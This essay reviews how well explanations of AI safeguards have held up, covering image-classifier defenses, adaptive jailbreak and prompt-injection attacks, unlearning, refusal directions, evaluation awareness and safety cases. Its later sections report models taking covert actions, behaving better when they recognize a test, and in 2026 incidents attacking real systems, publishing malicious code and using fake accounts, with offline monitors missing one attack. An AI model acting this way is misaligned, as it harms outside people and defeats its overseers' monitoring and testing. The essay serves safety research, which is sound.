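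Verma and Swami's explanation, which relies on the redundant codewords of error-correcting codes, doesn't require the attacker's search to fail, but it failed anyway. They had no good evidence about the worst case, and PixelDefend's explanation also lacked it. An explanation also has to be backed by evidence or a proof about the worst case, which typical attacks don't provide.

Adversarial training with a weak attack is a harder case, because it has the same objective and explanation as the version that survived. Mądry and colleagues trained networks on one-step attacks at 8/255 and found no robustness against PGD. The one-step attack produces such a narrow range of changes that a network can learn to recognize them. Cascade adversarial training, the weaker of the two versions that Athalye and colleagues tested, took its iterative examples from an earlier network and used only one-step attacks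 on the network it was training. Thermometer encoding also used a weak attack in training.

In these cases the explanation fails at a single assumption, that the attack used in training comes close to the worst case. Evaluators can test that assumption with a stronger attack. When Mądry and colleagues increased the attack from 7 steps to 20 on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 50.0% to 45.8%. On handwritten digits, going from 40 steps and one start to 100 steps and 20 starts lowered accuracy from 93.2% to 89.3%. PGD lowered accuracy to zero in the network Gomes described, which had been trained with a one-step attack.

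A one-step attack is sometimes strong enough for adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues note that when the perturbation limit is small, the loss is often nearly linear, so a single step finds almost the same examples as PGD. Fast adversarial training, a 2020 method that takes one step from a random starting point, has 43.21% robust accuracy on RobustBench, less than a percentage point below Mądry and colleagues' model. Zhang and colleagues mention the method as an idea that researchers had tried before and wrongly dismissed.

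Only three approaches have survived, so they could easily share some property by chance. Worst-case reasoning is a better candidate than most for the reason they survived, because it also helps explain why one version of adversarial training survived and a nearly identical one did not.

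## Have explanations of language-model safeguards fared better?

Safeguards for language models include training a model to refuse dangerous requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and trying to erase dangerous knowledge. In a jailbreak, a user tries to get help the model should refuse. In a prompt injection, an outsider plants instructions in something the model reads, such as an email, to make the model act against its user. Adaptive attacks have defeated most of the safeguards in the two studies described below, and two prominent explanations of what happens inside the models have proved too broad.

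### What changes with text

Image researchers can limit an attacker to changes of 8/255 per pixel and test the model against the worst case. Text has no agreed limit of this kind. A jailbreaker can usually write anything, so there is no clear equivalent of robust accuracy or a certified radius.

It is also harder to tell whether an attack worked. An evaluator can check whether a prompt injection made the model take the forbidden action, but judging a jailbreak means deciding whether the answer is harmful, which researchers often leave to another model. Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, warn that such grading may be subjective and inconsistent. An attack may also fool the grader instead of the safeguard, so Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, checked all their successful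 attacks by hand.

Definitions of success vary too. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, by Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), defines a "universal" jailbreak as one that works on a majority of the test questions, while *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the nonprofit FAR.AI, requires more than three quarters. The AI company Anthropic noted in 2026 that there was no agreed framework for describing how severe a jailbreak is, and drafted a five-level scale for jailbreaks used in cyberattacks. The scale rates a jailbreak by how much it adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, and how easy it is to use and to find. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, by Ferreira (2026), reports a similar proposal from an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum.

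Human attackers matter much more for language models than for images, where simple programs find adversarial examples far better than people can. Nasr and colleagues ran a contest with over 500 participants. On a selected set of scenarios, their automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants collectively succeeded every time. The comparison was uneven because it set hundreds of people against one program, and AI agents have since designed stronger automated attacks. Still, a test without skilled people can clearly miss many successful attacks.

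### Two counts

| Study | How it chose its sample | Success of earlier or ordinary attacks | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues | Twelve recent defenses, picked to cover a wide range of techniques | Near zero for most, according to the original papers | Above 90% for most |
| Zhan and colleagues | Eight defenses for agents, a "representative and practical subset" of earlier work | As low as 12% on one model, compared with 56% without a defense | Above 50% for all |

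These counts, like those for image classifiers, come from small samples that the attackers chose. The samples also overlap. Both include a detector from the company Protect AI and a defense that repeats the user's request after any untrusted text, so the two studies cover fewer than twenty different defenses.

Zhan and colleagues used 100 test cases and two small models. On one model, ordinary attacks succeeded only 9% of the time even without a defense, so much of the rise to over 50% came from using a stronger attack. Testing whether the defenses helped at all would require running equally strong attacks on the undefended model.

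Neither sample includes a defense that works mainly by restricting what an agent may do. Progent is one such defense, which checks an agent's actions against a policy enforced outside the model. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that a standard attack on Progent succeeded 4.2% of the time and an adaptive one 2.6%. The paper calls the contrast with other defenses "suggestive, not conclusive", which seems right. An adaptive attacker can always fall back on the standard attack, so a lower success rate means the adaptive attack was weak. Still, the explanation for this defense is promising, because a fixed policy could block an action even if the attacker had completely fooled the model. But Progent also uses a language model to update its policy, and that model could be fooled.

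### Does unlearning remove knowledge or hide it?

Unlearning alters a trained model to remove dangerous knowledge, for instance about biological weapons. It is supposed to work because nobody can extract knowledge the model doesn't have. If the knowledge were gone, this explanation would hold however skilled the attacker was, as the surviving explanations for image classifiers do.

Researchers usually test unlearning by asking the model multiple-choice questions. A low score could mean that the knowledge is gone, or that the model still has it but doesn't use it when asked directly.

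Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give a definition that separates these cases. Take a question whose answer nobody could work out from other knowledge, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If Y is the answer, θ the model's weights and U(θ) the weights after unlearning, the information is gone only if

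I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much can be learned about one quantity from another. If the organization had been founded in 1949 instead of 1948, the weights after unlearning should look the same, apart from chance variation in training.

Nobody can compute this for a real model, so Deeb and Roger tested it indirectly. They gave an evaluator some of the facts that a model had supposedly lost and checked whether other facts, which can't be inferred from those, came back. Most of the facts were harmless, such as the years of historical events. For knowledge from the model's original training, all three unlearning methods failed. The treated models scored at least 88% as high as an untreated model that had gone through the same test. Complete removal would have given a much lower figure. For example, if the untreated model scored 80%, guessing among four answers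 would give 25/80, or 31%.

Deeb and Roger also ran the controls that many attack papers lack. For a positive control, they taught a model some invented birthdays and then made it hide them without removing them from the weights. Hiding lowered its accuracy to 35%, and the test brought it back to 83%. For a negative control, they used a model that had never seen the birthdays, which reached only 31%.

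The test can still miss knowledge, for example if a model stores each fact in a different place. Unlearning worked better when the facts were invented birthdays that the model had learned in a short extra round of training. Two of the three methods then kept the recovery rate below 35%, which is close to complete removal. Deeb and Roger suspect that such late additions are superficial and easy to reverse. If so, researchers who test unlearning on facts they planted themselves will overestimate how well it works on other facts.

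*An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024) also concludes that hazardous knowledge was "never removed from the model". Perhaps the clearest evidence is that further training on harmless, unrelated material can bring the knowledge back, as *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) notes. That material doesn't contain the hazardous facts, so the model must have retained them.

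A more recent stress test shows how little the usual questions reveal. Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026), in *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, compared five methods on hazardous biology questions, first asking directly and then making deliberate attempts to extract the answers. They also asked harmless questions on closely related subjects. Two of the methods, RMU and simNPO, look alike on the direct questions:

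| Model (Llama-3-8B) | Direct questions | Best extraction attempt | Related harmless questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 69% | not run | 100% |
| RMU | 25% | 28% | 26% |
| simNPO | 26% | 60% | 29% |

Diamant and colleagues describe the RMU result as robust erasure, but Deeb and Roger recovered most of the knowledge after RMU had been applied. According to *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, RMU makes a model produce gibberish when a hazardous subject comes up. That would lower scores on both hazardous and related harmless questions without removing any knowledge. Some of the extraction attempts were also too weak to show whether the knowledge was gone. On a second model treated with simNPO, the best attempt got 41% of the answers, while simply asking got 46%.

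Some designers now make narrower claims. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) states that the mechanism of its methods "may not be true erasure". Others are trying to make the knowledge harder to restore. In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), attempts to restore biology knowledge raised accuracy to 63% after a standard unlearning method, but only to 36% when the paper's new method was added. This is a large improvement, but the new method still needs to be tested with a more extensive search, which Deeb and Roger used to fully recover the information from an earlier method with a similar aim.

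The explanation that a model is safe because it lacks harmful knowledge is more likely to be true if the model never learned that knowledge. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) describes early evidence that leaving certain harmful sources out of the training data can prevent dangerous capabilities while keeping benign ones. It is still unclear how precisely this method can separate the two.

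### Does a single direction control refusal?

Each layer of a language model represents a request as a long list of numbers. A "direction" is a pattern of increases and decreases in those numbers. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reports that one such direction is "both necessary and sufficient for refusal". Suppressing it made models comply with harmful requests they would normally refuse, and strengthening it made them refuse harmless ones.

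This is better evidence than most designers of image defenses had for their explanations, because the researchers changed the supposed cause and observed the effect. But finding one direction that works doesn't rule out others. In every model tested, *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found sets of up to five perpendicular directions that control refusal, and blends of those directions also work.

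Recognizing harm and refusing also seem to be separate. *Minionese* (2026) summarizes work by Zhao and colleagues (2025), who found one direction for harmfulness and another for refusal. A model can therefore still represent a request as harmful after a jailbreak stops it from refusing.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) explains why the original account looked so simple. The paper compares eleven kinds of refusal, such as refusals of dangerous requests, of incomplete questions and of tasks the model can't do. Each had its own direction, typically with a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6 to the others (0 would be perpendicular). Yet strengthening any of them had nearly the same effect, making the model refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless. The choice of direction mostly affected how the model worded its refusal.

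Suppressing a direction was more informative than strengthening it. Suppressing the safety direction nearly eliminated refusals on safety grounds, but the models still declined about 30% to 50% of the incomplete or impossible requests. The 2024 explanation therefore holds up fairly well for the safety refusals it was based on but not for refusal in general, and it was wrong to claim that there was a single direction.

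Even a correct explanation of refusal would not be a reason to expect the safeguard to hold. If a simple internal pattern controls refusal, the behavior is fragile because anyone who has the weights can easily target that pattern. AISI reports that basic techniques can cheaply remove refusal from models with public weights.

### Are these the same mistakes?

Unlearning has mostly failed in the same way as PixelDefend. Models do answer fewer direct questions after unlearning, and *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* found less of the targeted knowledge in their internal signals than after ordinary safety training. But the standard tests asked only direct questions, so they could not distinguish removing the knowledge from suppressing the answers.

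Nasr and colleagues also compare three defenses that train a model on known attacks to image classifiers trained on weak attacks. In both cases, the protection did not extend to stronger attacks. Two other defenses rely on a test that the attacker isn't supposed to know about, much as random padding relied on an unpredictable pattern. Secrecy helped one of them a little, since attacks succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of the defense and 95% with it. Nasr and colleagues consider adaptive evaluation of language-model defenses "strictly worse" than the evaluation of image defenses was a decade ago.

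The refusal claim is different because it was about a mechanism, not robustness, and researchers corrected it by experimenting on that mechanism. They did not have to break a safeguard to find that there was more than one refusal direction.

### Raising the attacker's cost

Slowing an attack can help prevent misuse of a language model, although Athalye and colleagues didn't regard an image classifier as more robust just because an attack took ten times as long. Many would-be attackers have limited skill and patience, and a company can detect repeated attempts and close the account. A safeguard can therefore be worth having even if an expert can defeat it, provided its designers claim only that it makes attacks take more time and effort.

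AISI found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested, but some took much more effort than others. An expert needed 10 minutes to find one for one system and over 7 hours, about 40 times as long, for another that was released six months later with safeguards against biological misuse. AISI attributes the increase to additional layers of safeguards, including better safety training, real-time monitoring and faster repair of known weaknesses. The comparison covers only two systems and one of the best-defended subjects, and AISI found much less progress elsewhere.

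More detailed figures are available for Anthropic's classifiers, which monitor conversations for dangerous content. Cunningham and colleagues paid people to attack successive versions of the classifiers, using eight test questions. An attack counted as a serious failure if it got detailed answers to more than five of the questions.

| Version | Attack queries | Serious failures | Attacks that answered all eight |
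|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 695,000 | 13 | 4, after 27 hours each on average |
| Reads question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 1, after 100 hours |
| Cheaper two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |

The second version had about half as many serious failures per query as the first, but the difference could easily be luck. At the first version's rate, 226,000 queries would produce about four failures, and the chance of seeing two or fewer is about one in five. For the third version, experts outside the paid program found universal jailbreaks, with substantial effort.

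In more than 1,700 hours of attempts, no attack got the final version to answer all eight questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would. That is encouraging, but *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) estimates that people had already spent 4,720 hours attacking the original design, and later testing still found new weaknesses in it. Cunningham and colleagues themselves write that no defense is perfectly robust.

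In July 2026, FAR.AI reported in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that $58 was enough to find a universal jailbreak, meaning one that worked in every domain tested, for Grok 4.5, the weakest of four leading models. It found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000. These figures assume a low-effort attacker using FAR.AI's own tools, so an expert might pay far less.

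Failure rates per attempt also give a rough idea of how much effort an attack takes. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists a 1.4% chance that a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons succeeds against GPT-6.2 Astra, and a 5.7% chance for Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 50 tries for an even chance of success against GPT-6.2 Astra and 12 against Gemini 4 Neon. In practice they aren't, because attackers learn from failures and companies may block them.

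The explanation that layers make a system harder to attack is plausible but not well tested. If two filters each miss 10% of attacks and their mistakes are unrelated, together they miss only 1%. But if both miss the same attacks, the second filter adds nothing. The image defense based on error-correcting codes assumed unrelated mistakes, and that assumption failed. Nasr and colleagues got past combinations of detectors as well as single ones. AISI's two systems differed in several ways at once, so we can't tell from the results which layer helped. Removing one layer at a time and attacking the rest with equal effort would be a better test.

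AISI argues that even temporary protection can create an "adaptation buffer", a period in which society prepares before dangerous capabilities become cheap and widely available. The length of this buffer depends partly on the least protected models, because someone who wants help with an attack has no reason to spend $14,000 breaking one model if another that can help just as much costs $58 to break.

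## How well tested are explanations of aligned behavior?

Jailbreak safeguards are meant to stop people from misusing a model, but a model can also do harm that nobody asked for. Researchers call a model aligned if it acts as its developers and users intend, and misaligned if it doesn't.

Suppose a model completes 200 simulated tasks in which it could cheat or cause damage, and does neither. Its developer might claim that it behaved well in the tests, that it will behave well in use, and that it does so because training gave it good values. The tests establish only the first claim. Even for tasks of the same kind, 200 clean results are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 1.8% (the top of the 95% confidence interval). They provide even less evidence about why the model behaved well.

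### Rivals to good values

At least three other explanations predict the same clean results, and more than one of them can be true of the same model.

- The model isn't capable of the harm. It might try if it saw a way, so making the harmful action easier should produce more failures.
- The model recognizes the test, which is called evaluation awareness. Making the test look more real, or suppressing the recognition, should produce more failures.
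- The model learned only the surface pattern of its training cases. It gives the approved response in situations that resemble them, and failures should appear in unfamiliar ones.

Models have recognized tests since at least 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus wrote that an out-of-place sentence in a document was probably there to test it. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) compares this problem to psychology experiments, where people behave differently when they know someone is studying them.

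Evaluation awareness can make a model look much better without changing how it behaves in use. If a model misbehaves at a rate r when it doesn't suspect a test and never when it does, and it recognizes a share a of the tests, the measured rate is

m = (1 − a) · r

Suppose two models misbehave 5% of the time when they believe the situation is real, and never when they recognize a test. If one recognizes no tests and the other recognizes 90% of them, the first will misbehave in 5% of tests and the second in 0.5%.

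### Training against covert actions

In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception, trained the models o3 and o4-mini to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding a mistake. The models learned to reason about a written set of principles before acting. In more than 180 test environments unlike the training ones, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

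This design provides fairly good evidence against two of the rival explanations. The models probably didn't lack the ability to act covertly, because they had done so before the training. Testing them in new environments also makes it less likely that they had learned only the surface pattern of the training cases, though all the environments were artificial.

Evaluation awareness was the main complication. The models often wrote in their chain of thought (the reasoning a model produces before it answers) that someone was probably testing their alignment. The researchers found causal evidence that such thoughts made the models take fewer covert actions, and that the absence of such thoughts made them take more. They concluded that awareness might explain part of the improvement.

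Awareness probably doesn't explain the whole drop. For it alone to lower o3's rate from 13% to 0.4%, the trained model would have to recognize at least 97% of the tests, by the formula above. That is demanding but not impossible, since a model may recognize a test without writing that it has. A mixture of better behavior and better recognition seems more likely, though the results don't show how much each contributes.

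### Suppressing the recognition of a test

Instead of making a test more realistic, researchers can try to stop the model from recognizing it. They look for a direction in the model's internal activity that distinguishes test-like text from realistic text, then subtract it while the model works:

h′ = h − α · v

In activation steering, h is the list of numbers in one layer, v is the direction, and α sets the strength of the change. If the model behaves well only because it recognizes the test, this change should make it start to behave badly.

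Anthropic used this method before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. According to Tim Hua, a researcher who has worked on a similar project, the model had become more aware of tests during its later training. Anthropic suppressed some directions that came from pairs of sentences introducing a scenario as fictional or real, and others that were features found by a sparse autoencoder. This made the model mention tests less often and sometimes made it misbehave more. In one set of scenarios, misaligned responses rose from 0% to 8%.

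The original 0% was therefore partly a product of the test. But the model still behaved well in 92% of cases, so recognition either wasn't the whole explanation or wasn't fully suppressed. The increase might also have another cause. One of the suppressed features was labeled "AI safety", and weakening it might reduce a model's tendency to act safely rather than its ability to recognize tests. Like removing the blur filter, suppressing features can change more than the supposed cause.

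The results for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released to selected organizations in April 2026, were more specific. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on the model's system card, reports signs of unspoken test awareness in about 29% of transcripts. Suppressing this awareness and related directions, such as sensitivity to monitoring, made the model cooperate more with people who wanted to misuse it but had little effect on deception, power-seeking or self-preservation. Recognizing tests therefore seems to explain some of the model's refusals to help with misuse, but there is less evidence that it explains the rest of its good behavior.

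A null result of this kind is only as reliable as the steering used to get it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that steering several open models toward the "test" side made them mention tests more often, but the size of the increase varied a lot between models. Strong steering could also break the models. Qwen3-32B, for example, returned empty answers at some settings. Most of the models hardly ever mentioned tests before steering, which leaves little room to measure a decrease. A model may also represent internally that it is being tested without saying so, so a fall in such remarks doesn't prove that the recognition is gone.

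Steering tests need a positive control, a model known to act differently when it recognizes an evaluation. Hua and his colleagues have trained such models, so they can check whether steering reveals the difference. If it does, a null result on an ordinary model is stronger evidence that the model has no such difference, although a behavior added by extra training may be easier to expose than one that developed over the whole of a model's training.

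### An explanation that failed

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity exercises. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. The instructions had said the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. The models kept referring to the internet as a simulation, so Anthropic explained the attacks as mistakes about the facts. On this account, the models would not have attacked anyone they knew to be real.

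Anthropic then tested the explanation by restarting Mythos 5 from points in the transcript with altered evidence. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Copies of the model that saw the same computer outputs without the preceding context were much more likely to read them as signs of a real system. In September, Anthropic withdrew its first explanation and attributed the attacks to biased reasoning and recklessness. It also regretted making strong claims about the model's beliefs based only on what the model said.

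An internal research model that stopped partway through an attack may have done so by luck rather than because of good values. The model had broken into outside accounts and stopped as soon as it realized they were real. But when Anthropic used the same method and reran the model from earlier points, the model continued the attack most of the time.

In a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which had deliberately allowed internet access, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the most serious run, it submitted malicious code to a real developer's project and used fake accounts to press for approval. The developer never approved the code.

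*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replayed this attack in a simulation. Each run started from a summary of the model's work just before it submitted the code, with up to 16 added statements indicating that the developer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. Some copies of the model then continued the task for up to 50 turns, while others answered direct questions about it. After about four additions, the copies that were questioned usually answered that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. Even with all 16, the copies that continued the task attacked in every run. Adding a further section that said "DO NOT ATTACK" prevented the attack in 22 of 25 runs.

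Asking Mythos 5 questions would have shown that it knew what it should do, but not whether it would do it ten hours into a difficult task. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that alignment training may carry over better to direct questions than to long tasks, which is a version of the surface-pattern explanation. They call their evidence that training is the cause indirect, because they had no access to the training details. Five other models also often attacked after saying that this would harm a real person, although for three of them the gap between answers and actions was no longer clear when they were asked only whether the developer was real.

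### The same score for different reasons

Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 simulated scenarios. Each gave the model a hacking exercise with a permitted target and a record of failed attempts to reach it. They measured how often the model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. When it didn't try, they read its chain of thought to find out why.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given when it didn't |
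|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same perfect score, but GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it saw obstacles, such as being unable to create an account, while Opus 5.5 mostly objected to the attack itself. If these reasons are genuine, removing the obstacles would make GPT-5.5 more dangerous and have little effect on Opus 5.5. GPT-5.5's more capable successors, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, did attack more often. But GPT-6 Astra's attack rate is hard to interpret because the model stated in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated.

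Anthropic's newer models did far better than Mythos 5. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic thinks better alignment training may have contributed, but AISI can't rule out that the newer models were careful because they recognized the test.

AISI's doubts are well founded. The possibility of an alignment test came up in only 2% of Mythos 5's runs, but much more often in those of the newer Anthropic models. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 afterward what the exercise was for, 45% of its answers identified a test of alignment, so models can apparently recognize tests they don't mention (though the question itself may have prompted the suspicion). But by the formula above, a model would have to recognize over 98% of the scenarios as tests for recognition alone to bring a rate of 60% down to 1%.

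Anthropic has some evidence for its explanation from a direct test of the supposed cause, like those in the refusal experiments. When it added more alignment exercises to a model's training, biased reasoning decreased on an evaluation not used in training. But the decrease was measured by a test, and the extra training could also have made the model better at recognizing such tests.

The size of the improvement also depends on the test. In Anthropic's simulation, which had no solution within the permitted scope, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 about 30%. The two newer models scored 1% and 0.3% in AISI's scenarios, but both often continued the attack in AISI's replay, which started with the malicious code about to be submitted. An explanation based on good values should explain why they often refuse to start an attack but continue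 one already under way.

### METR's review

A developer can argue that risk is low because a model is unlikely to try to cause a catastrophe, because it couldn't succeed, or because safeguards would stop it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) uses all three arguments. It first claims that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities". It also claims that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, partly because of the company's alignment tests, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm. One limitation it lists is that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

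METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, assessed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published in October. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was indeed low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of the safeguards or the alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

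They worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report, where examples missing from the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic's own experiments also found that its offline monitors, which read a model's reasoning after the fact, would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because that reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. Newer monitors that can block an action as it happens caught the attack reliably.

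METR and Anthropic agree on the level of risk, so the difference may seem academic. It matters because an argument from limited capability expires. Suppose p is the chance that a model makes a serious attempt to cause a catastrophe and s is the chance that the attempt succeeds, so the risk is p·s. Suppose also that the evidence about p is so weak that it could be anything from 0.1% to 10%. With s at 0.01%, the risk is at most 0.001%, and nobody needs to know p any better. With s at 50%, the risk could be anywhere from 0.05% to 5%, and the weak evidence about p has become the main problem. (All these figures are made up.)

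More capable models are already making such arguments harder to defend. In April 2026, Anthropic rated its overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". By August it had raised the rating for misalignment to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on that month's report. The commentary also notes that the company's best tests of whether models can automate AI research had become too easy to be informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but considered it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated AI research.

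In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that companies' safety claims are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. She wants outside investigators to produce much more evidence and publish as much of it as possible. She thinks it is hard to tell whether training has just taught models to game the alignment tests.

### Can interpretability settle the matter?

Interpretability research looks inside a model, so it could in principle distinguish a model that behaves well because it has good values from one that behaves well because it recognizes a test, even when their behavior is identical. But the field has a history of convincing mistakes, sometimes called interpretability illusions. In 2021, researchers at Google found that the sentences that most strongly activated a given part of BERT, an early language model, seemed to share one clear theme in one collection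 of texts and a different theme in another. In 2023, another group showed that changing a model's activations along a chosen direction can produce the expected behavior through a route that the model doesn't normally use. Steering alone therefore can't show that a model uses that direction in normal operation.

One analysis of Mythos Preview addressed this second problem. *Section 4b*, part of the same set of notes on the system card, describes how researchers investigated why the model sometimes took reckless and destructive actions. Steering toward positive emotions such as calm made the model deliberate less and take more destructive actions. Steering toward frustration, or toward a cautious and perfectionist persona, had the opposite effect. The researchers also found that in transcripts without steering, activity for positive emotions was higher than usual before destructive actions,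 while activity for negative emotions and rigor was lower.

This is better evidence than steering alone, because the explanation led to a correct prediction about normal operation. Few people would have guessed the result beforehand. But the explanation covers only one kind of bad behavior in one model, and finding a pattern in past transcripts is easier than predicting which new situations will cause trouble.

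Mythos 5 provided a test in new situations a few months later, with mixed results. Anthropic had already seen milder recklessness and biased reasoning in related models, so it had identified the right problems. But its audit before release did not show how severe they were, and the company had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. After the incident, Anthropic's interpretability methods "weakly suggested" that some of the model's statements about being in a simulation didn't match its internal state, but the experiments with altered evidence were more informative.

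Findings on evaluation awareness also vary between models, so an internal explanation that holds for one model may need retesting on its successor. No one has yet shown that researchers can tell from a model's internal activity that it will behave well in situations unlike any they have tried.

### How far does the comparison with image classifiers go?

As with jailbreaks, there is no equivalent of the 8/255 limit to define the situations in which a model should behave well, and people can disagree about whether it did. For example, an attack on a simulated developer harms nobody, but it may still break the rules of the exercise.

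An adversarial example matters because an attacker will look for it. An aligned model often has no attacker and mostly has to handle situations that arise on their own, so how often it fails matters more than whether it can fail. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for unintended internet access and found four incidents of this severity, though most of those transcripts probably offered no opportunity for one. A low average is reassuring about ordinary use but is weak evidence about the rare situations that combine a hard task, a tempting shortcut and the means to take it. Deliberately searching for those situations resembles an adaptive attack, and AISI did roughly this when it edited its summaries.

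Alignment tests can err in both directions, whereas gradient masking can only make a classifier look too robust. A model that recognizes an alignment test may look better than it is. But a model that correctly concludes its targets are simulated may attack them even though it would have spared real ones, and so look worse than it is. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such attacks as important evidence of misalignment anyway, partly because some models have claimed to be in a simulation when they weren't. That seems right after Mythos 5, but such attacks are still weaker evidence than an adversarial example.

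Alignment research most resembles robustness research in that passing the original test doesn't show why a model passed. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 could both score 0% for different reasons, just as a classifier could resist PGD whether or not it is robust.

The closest parallel is image networks trained on one-step attacks, which learned to make those attacks fail but remained vulnerable to stronger ones. Training a language model on recognizable alignment tests could have a similar effect, because a model that behaves well only when it recognizes a test would receive the same reward as one that always behaves well. A stronger attack exposed the image networks' weakness, but the language model's may be harder to detect, because a model that reasons about whether it is being tested may also recognize a stronger test.

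## What should a safety case demand of such explanations?

An explanation of why a model behaves well matters most when someone is deciding whether to deploy the model. Several AI companies have committed to justifying such decisions with safety cases or similar documents. The UK nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), and makers of cars, medical systems and military aircraft now use them too.

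### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

A common notation for safety cases has four kinds of parts. The blur filter from the first section can illustrate them:

- A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "The classifier keeps 60% accuracy against every attack within 8/255."
- An argument connects a claim to subclaims or evidence and explains why they are enough to support it.
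- Evidence can be a test result, a proof, a calculation or a survey of experts.
- A defeater is a possible fact that would make the evidence invalid or insufficient, such as "The filter spoils the gradients that PGD follows."

A decomposition argument splits a claim into parts. The robustness claim might become "The filter removes nearly all of the attacker's changes" and "The classifier can handle whatever gets through." A substitution argument replaces a claim with one that is easier to support, such as "The classifier keeps 60% accuracy under PGD." It needs a side-claim to justify the replacement, in this case that PGD finds nearly all the adversarial examples that exist. Many designers of broken image defenses made this substitution and gave little or no support for the side-claim.

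In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) give the example of a claim that a drone can safely fly in the current wind. Its defeater is "unless unexpected wind shear or turbulence occurs at higher altitudes." They reviewed 46 papers and found that engineers mostly record defeaters ad hoc. Their proposed card records who raised the doubt and why, where it applies, what anyone has done about it, what risk remains, and what should prompt a reassessment.

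### Where an explanation enters

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, show how a whole case might rest on an explanation. Their hypothetical system is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by faking results. To prevent this, the company trains the agent through debate. Two AI systems argue about the answer to a question, a judge decides who is right, and training rewards them accordingly. The case makes four main claims:

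1. Training has reached an approximate equilibrium, meaning that neither debater could do much better by changing its strategy.
2. In any such equilibrium, the agent gives wrong answers in at most a small share ε′ of cases.
3. The error rate stays below a slightly higher limit ε during deployment, because the training continues.
4. An agent with an error rate of ε can't cause unacceptable harm.

The explanation, contained in the first two claims, is that the agent is honest because it has learned to play a game well and honesty is the winning strategy. Buhl and colleagues define honesty here as giving correct answers. The explanation for adversarial training has the same form and also depends on training getting close to its objective.

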